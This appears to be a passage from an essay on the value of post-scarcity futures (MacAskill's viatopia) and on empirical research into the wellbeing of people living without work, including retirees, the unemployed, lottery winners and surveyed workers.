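If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, the common-sense utopia has only a ten-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned against concluding that such a world would be bleak, saying that their way of measuring value has a "missing mood". The joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and might far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. The fraction can be small because the best feasible future is so valuable, and the possibility of that future doesn't make life in the utopia any worse.

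The low fraction therefore gives the inhabitants no reason to be discontented with their own lives. It matters, if at all, to people deciding what future to bring about. Even they might be easier to satisfy than the linear view suggests. Moorhouse described somebody who wants her own surroundings to be as she likes them and the rest of the universe to be free of horrors, and who doesn't mind what else fills it. Others might want things that people with different values could provide while giving up little that they care about, so that everyone could get most of what they wanted through trade. He thinks such positions are less secure than they look, but not hopeless.

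A reader in the same discussion accepted that near-best futures are rare and asked why anyone should steer towards one. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared reaching eutopia to sailing to a small island. The reader instead compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably reached better waters. He argued that people will probably miss the island whatever they do, so they should choose the approach that does the most good along the way.

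### Keeping good options open

MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would be like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) develops his alternative, which is to aim for a viatopia, defined as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society could do this without knowing what the best future looks like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still tell that a good education will keep her options open.

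He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, and past generations who did so designed worlds that look dreadful to their descendants. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problems one at a time and have no larger goal. MacAskill thinks the protopian approach would fail during a rapid change such as the arrival of superintelligent machines, when many huge problems would come at once and people would have to decide which to tackle first.

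His provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as habits of reflection, debates that better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to keep all this going.

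This approach suits people who disagree about what is good in itself, because they can still agree on things that are useful for nearly any goal. It also guards against a planner maximising an incomplete measure, since nobody would yet have the authority to fill the world with one kind of life.

But the agreement would last only until people had to choose among the options they had kept open, some of which exclude others. Moorhouse notes that some people want the future to remain recognisably human, while others think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with new kinds of beings in charge. A society could debate this for centuries while remaining human, but if it handed control to such beings for a trial period, it could not be sure of getting it back. Waiting also leaves fewer resources for whatever turns out to be best, because each generation spends some on reflection and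 safety.

Another reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down", always staying ready to improve and never settling on how to live. That would suit people who think the search is part of what makes a future good. MacAskill describes viatopia as an intermediate stage, and on his view a society that never moved past it could miss most of the value it had been preparing for. The difference may be smaller in practice, because people who had not yet decided what the best future was could still marry, build boats and put on plays. They could also set aside separate places for contemplatives and explorers while they debated the rest.

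## What is known about people who are secure without working

Some real people live rather like the imaginary woman of fifty who swims, watches films and has no job. Retired people, lottery winners and the spouses of high earners can often do without a wage, and unemployed people live without work whether or not they can afford to. None of them lives in Suits's Utopia or Bostrom's solved world, but studies of them can test some of the predictions that writers make about how people in such places would feel.

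In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on these groups from psychology, sociology and economics. They work for Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company with a stake in how people think about losing work to machines. They chose the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol, and favoured those that followed the same people for years or used natural experiments such as factory closures.

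The results depend on whether researchers measure mood, life satisfaction or health. Mood is how people feel from hour to hour. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of her life as a whole, for example, whether she agrees that it is close to her ideal. Health is separate, since someone can be ill but cheerful. A hedonist should care most about mood, while a preference theorist may learn more from life satisfaction because it partly reflects whether people have what they want.

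### Losing a job

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and their mental health is worse. Studies of factory closures, which put everyone out of work whatever their state of mind, find the same harm. This suggests that the gap is not only due to unhappy or ill people being more likely to lose their jobs. Chan and colleagues add that lost income doesn't fully explain the harm, and that the harm grows the longer people are out of work.

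Mood is different. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good over an average day as employed people do, because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man rates his eight hours at work at 4 out of 10 and his eight hours of leisure at 7. His average is 5.5. An unemployed woman is worried, so she rates her leisure at only 6, and she spends two hours a day on job applications, which she rates at 2. Her average is

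(2 × 2 + 14 × 6) / 16 = 5.5.

Her days feel as good as his on average, although she enjoys her free time less than he does.

Losing a job can severely harm health. In a Danish study of factory closures, workers who lost their jobs were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year, and still 11 per cent more likely to die twenty years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so even a 79 per cent increase means a small number of extra deaths. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of the increase. A hedonist can't treat the finding about mood as proof that unemployment is harmless, since depression is painful and an early death ends all pleasure.

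The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a purpose they share with others. David Fryer replied that unemployment harms people mainly through lack of money, which stops them from planning their lives. A study of unemployed Australians partly supported both. Money trouble was the best predictor of their well-being, but status, a timetable and shared purpose also predicted it, while company and regular activity did not.

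Material security would remove the financial hardship of not working, but the loss of status and purpose would need another remedy. One study found that factory closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Americans and Europeans also differ in their attitudes to work, so safety nets may not explain the whole difference.

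### Changing only the name

When unemployed people in Germany reach pension age, they become retired instead of unemployed. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which people who made this change became significantly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 per cent less depression once people passed early retirement age, again without a significant rise in state payments or social activity.

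The most likely explanation is that other people expect a man to work at sixty but not at sixty-six, so he can stop feeling ashamed of not working. He may also be relieved to stop applying for jobs he never gets. Neither problem would exist in a society where nobody needed a job. The harm of unemployment is therefore poor evidence about such a society, though some of that harm may have nothing to do with shame. The German study found that people became more satisfied when they retired, but this doesn't show that they had lost nothing by being out of work.

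A British study found that unemployment did less damage to people's state of mind if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. This was true of regions even though jobs are harder to find where unemployment is high. However, the Danish study found that deaths after a job loss rose more where local unemployment was high, so having other unemployed people nearby doesn't seem to protect people's health.

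### Choosing to stop

Retired people usually do well. More than 90 per cent of retired Americans say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing changed little for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and rose for about 5 per cent. It found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low. But it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who fared badly.

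Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people feel that illness, a layoff or family duties forced them to retire. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even when researchers allow for differences in income, earlier jobs and health. Some of the remaining gap may come from temperament, since pessimistic people may be more likely to say they were forced to retire.

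Lack of choice, rather than leisure, may also explain the harm Keynes saw among the wives of wealthy men, since custom may have kept them from working. Chan and colleagues cite a study of mothers in which those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, faring worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

Researchers have compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement lowers cognitive ability, perhaps because people lose abilities they stop using. On average, retired people also report slightly less purpose, but those who leave physically hard jobs in which they had little say often gain it. For example, a hospital porter with a bad back may find more purpose in his allotment than he did at work, while a surgeon may miss operating for years.

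A little voluntary work seems to help. In some studies, older people who volunteer for an hour a week have better health and a stronger sense of purpose than those who don't, with little further gain beyond two hours. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and following people over time only partly corrects for this. If the finding is right, people need much less work than Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

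These results count against Keynes's forecast that comfortable people without work will soon be miserable, but not against James's theory. James judged lives by whether they deserved admiration, and a man who spends his retirement watching television could be content without deserving it.

### Winning the lottery

Lottery winners differ from most retired people, who are old and have earned their rest over decades. Winners can be any age, and they get their money by luck. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compares Swedish lottery players who had won large prizes with similar players who had not, using a survey taken between 5 and 22 years after a draw and methods of analysis fixed in advance.

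People who won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. Satisfaction with their finances explained much of this. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research, the survey asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and its mental health questions covered sleep, anxiety and whether they felt important. Similarly, when people become unemployed, their life satisfaction falls but their everyday mood may hardly change. Gaining or losing material security seems to affect what people think of their lives more than how they feel day to day.

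Chan and colleagues report that in several American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners went on working. They take this to show that work has value beyond money, but some winners may have kept working because they still needed the income. In the Swedish study the average prize was just under $400,000 in today's money, which would not support a thirty-year-old for life. In one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, but those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If a similar share of winners kept working in that study, those who stopped must have won roughly $20 million on average. A few enormous prizes may account for that figure, but the winners who could most easily afford to stop seem to have been more likely to do so.

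Many lottery winners used the money to work less without quitting. Some Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Winners who thought of work as central to who they were, or who already had rewarding jobs, were the most likely to keep working.

Lottery winners own their money, but other people who live without earning depend on somebody who could stop paying. A wife supported by her husband, for example, is not fully secure, even if the couple is rich. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage, and when couples divorce after fifty, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for the man.

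Whole populations can depend on a payer too. Most Gulf states once gave the majority of their working citizens well-paid government jobs, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. But private jobs are harder and less secure, so this comparison can't show whether having a job makes people happier than having none. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies and often met protests with repression.

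### What workers say they would do

Lottery studies don't isolate how much people like their jobs, because a winner who quits gives up her wages. *What is Work For?* by Jacobs (2026) comes closer by asking people to imagine leaving work without losing income. The survey, which Google DeepMind supported, covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The Indian respondents were mostly graduates in office jobs, so they don't represent India's workers.

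Jacobs asked workers how important various features of a job were to them and grouped the answers under four headings: pay and benefits; purpose, learning and contributing to society (which he calls intrinsic motivation); belonging and company; and status. He classified each worker by the heading with the highest average score. Of the 6,224 people he could classify, a third valued their jobs mainly for intrinsic reasons. They make up about 29 per cent of all workers in the survey, including the 882 he left out, most of whom had scored all four headings the same.

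Even the lower figure may be too high. About a third of the classified workers had headings tied for first place, and Jacobs settled ties in favour of the heading that fewer workers had rated that highly. This often put someone who cared equally about pay and purpose under purpose. The intrinsic heading also combines things that philosophers would separate. A nurse who values her job because it makes a difference values it partly as a means to her patients' recovery. If machines could cure her patients without her, that reason would disappear, whereas someone who loves learning could go on learning.

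Jacobs then offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, rising in steps from 60 to 120 per cent of their salary. They would keep benefits such as health cover and pensions. Just over half would leave for 80 per cent of their salary and about three-quarters for 100 per cent. A fifth would not leave even for 120 per cent.

In his model, the income a worker needs in order to leave depends on three things:

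income needed = salary + (other value of the job − other value of being without it).

The other value of the job includes company and purpose, and the other value of being without it includes free time. Suppose a woman earns £40,000 and would leave for £32,000, which is 80 per cent of her salary and the median answer among all workers when refusals are included. She may like her colleagues and believe in her work, but the other value of being without the job must then exceed the other value of the job by £8,000 a year for her. Jacobs stresses that many people value their jobs for reasons other than money, and the answers support this. But by his formula, most of them place a higher value on the non-financial benefits of being without the job.

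This seems to conflict with the lottery studies, where most people stayed at work. The difference may be that a lottery winner who quits loses her salary, while someone who accepts Jacobs's offer at 100 per cent loses no income. The survey is therefore better than the lottery studies at separating love of the job from the wish for more money. But nobody in the survey actually had to quit, and people often act differently from how they answer surveys.

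Jacobs also asked what people would do if they lost their jobs and received a basic income. They could choose several activities.

| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of classified workers | Would refuse 120% of salary | Would volunteer or care for family | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
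| Status | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |

Among those who worked mainly for the pay, 79 per cent chose at least one kind of leisure, such as rest or travel, and 39 per cent chose paid work or a business, so at least 18 per cent must have chosen both. Jacobs says that this group would in effect retire, but many people seem to want a mixture of rest and effort once they can afford it, like the Swedish winners who took a few weeks off and then went back to work.

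Material security may not satisfy people's desire for status. Workers who valued status most would accept the lowest income to leave their jobs, perhaps because they hoped to find something more prestigious. Keynes thought the wish to outdo others might never be satisfied. A guaranteed income would give people with that wish more time to compete.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

Unlike these studies, *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, compares whole societies. It uses a Gallup poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say yes when Gallup asked, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" In a passage quoted by Today, Oishi and Diener write that the "overwhelming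 majority" of people in poor nations said yes.

This finding gives only limited support to Tolstoy's view that the labouring poor knew how to live and the rich did not, because the study measured national wealth, not struggle, and religion explained part of the difference. People in poor countries were more religious, and this still helped to explain the result after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. They suggested that religion gives people a way to make sense of extreme hardship (Association for Psychological Science, *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*).

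Americans who are more satisfied with their lives also tend to find more meaning in them, but countries with higher average satisfaction tend to have lower average meaning. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of such findings, puts the correlation between the country averages at −0.33. That leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation between countries unexplained, so a country can be high on both. The review compares this pattern with religion and happiness. Religious people tend to be happier than their neighbours, but the most religious countries tend to be less happy, perhaps because people turn to religion when life is hard.

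If that is right, a secure society might lose some of its religion along with its hardship. *Could Wealth Make Religiosity Less Needed for Subjective Well-Being?* cites studies in which religiosity declined as economies grew and as individuals became richer. Mond gave a similar explanation for the absence of God from the World State. People would then lose a belief that gave their lives a place in something larger, but a society could offer them that without keeping them poor. A comparison of countries in a single year can't show whether other beliefs or causes could take religion's place.

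The poll also measured a feeling, which Wolf distinguishes from meaning itself. The drugged Sisyphus would surely say that his life has an important purpose, and an exhausted woman who has spent ten years nursing disabled children might say that hers has none. On Wolf's view, both could be wrong. People in poor countries may really have more meaning in their lives, since many look after large families who depend on them, but their answers can't prove it.

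### Satisfied, meaningful or interesting

Oishi and the psychologist Erin Westgate later proposed that a life can be good because it is psychologically rich, even if it is neither happy nor meaningful. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. A woman who has worked on a trawler, learned Georgian, married badly and once got lost in a desert may have had less pleasure and done less good than her sister, who keeps bees in the village where they were born. Many people would still find her life enviable in its way.

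Richness in this sense is close to novelty, but it also requires that experiences change a person's outlook. Williams thought an endless life would run out of novelty. Elina Makropulos had lived through three centuries of events that no longer changed anything for her. A rich life can include suffering without depending on it. The desert gave the woman a new idea of how little she needed, but Georgian poetry may have done the same.

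The measures that Chan and colleagues describe cover mood, satisfaction, purpose and health, but none directly measures how varied or interesting a life is. A retired man could score well on all of them even if each year was almost the same as the last. Bostrom's worry is that a contented life could still be boring, so evidence that retired people are content can't settle it. Asking people whether their lives are interesting would be a closer test, but it would still miss cases like Peer, who would say that his table legs were fascinating.

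### People whom nobody needs

Everyone in these studies still lived in a world where effort was useful. A nurse who wins the lottery and goes back to her ward is still helping patients who need her. A retired man who drives his neighbours to hospital is saving them a taxi fare. People in Bostrom's solved world would be useful only in ways that depend on other people wanting them in particular.

Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. That might be because they like to be useful, or because they like to be thanked, which would still be possible in a solved world. A researcher could try to separate these explanations by studying volunteers whose work turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose food bank volunteers learn that a machine could have packed all their boxes overnight, but the manager kept it off because they enjoyed coming. Bostrom's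 worry about purpose would look less serious if they kept packing as cheerfully as before, and more serious if most of them stayed home the following week, though some might come back for the company.
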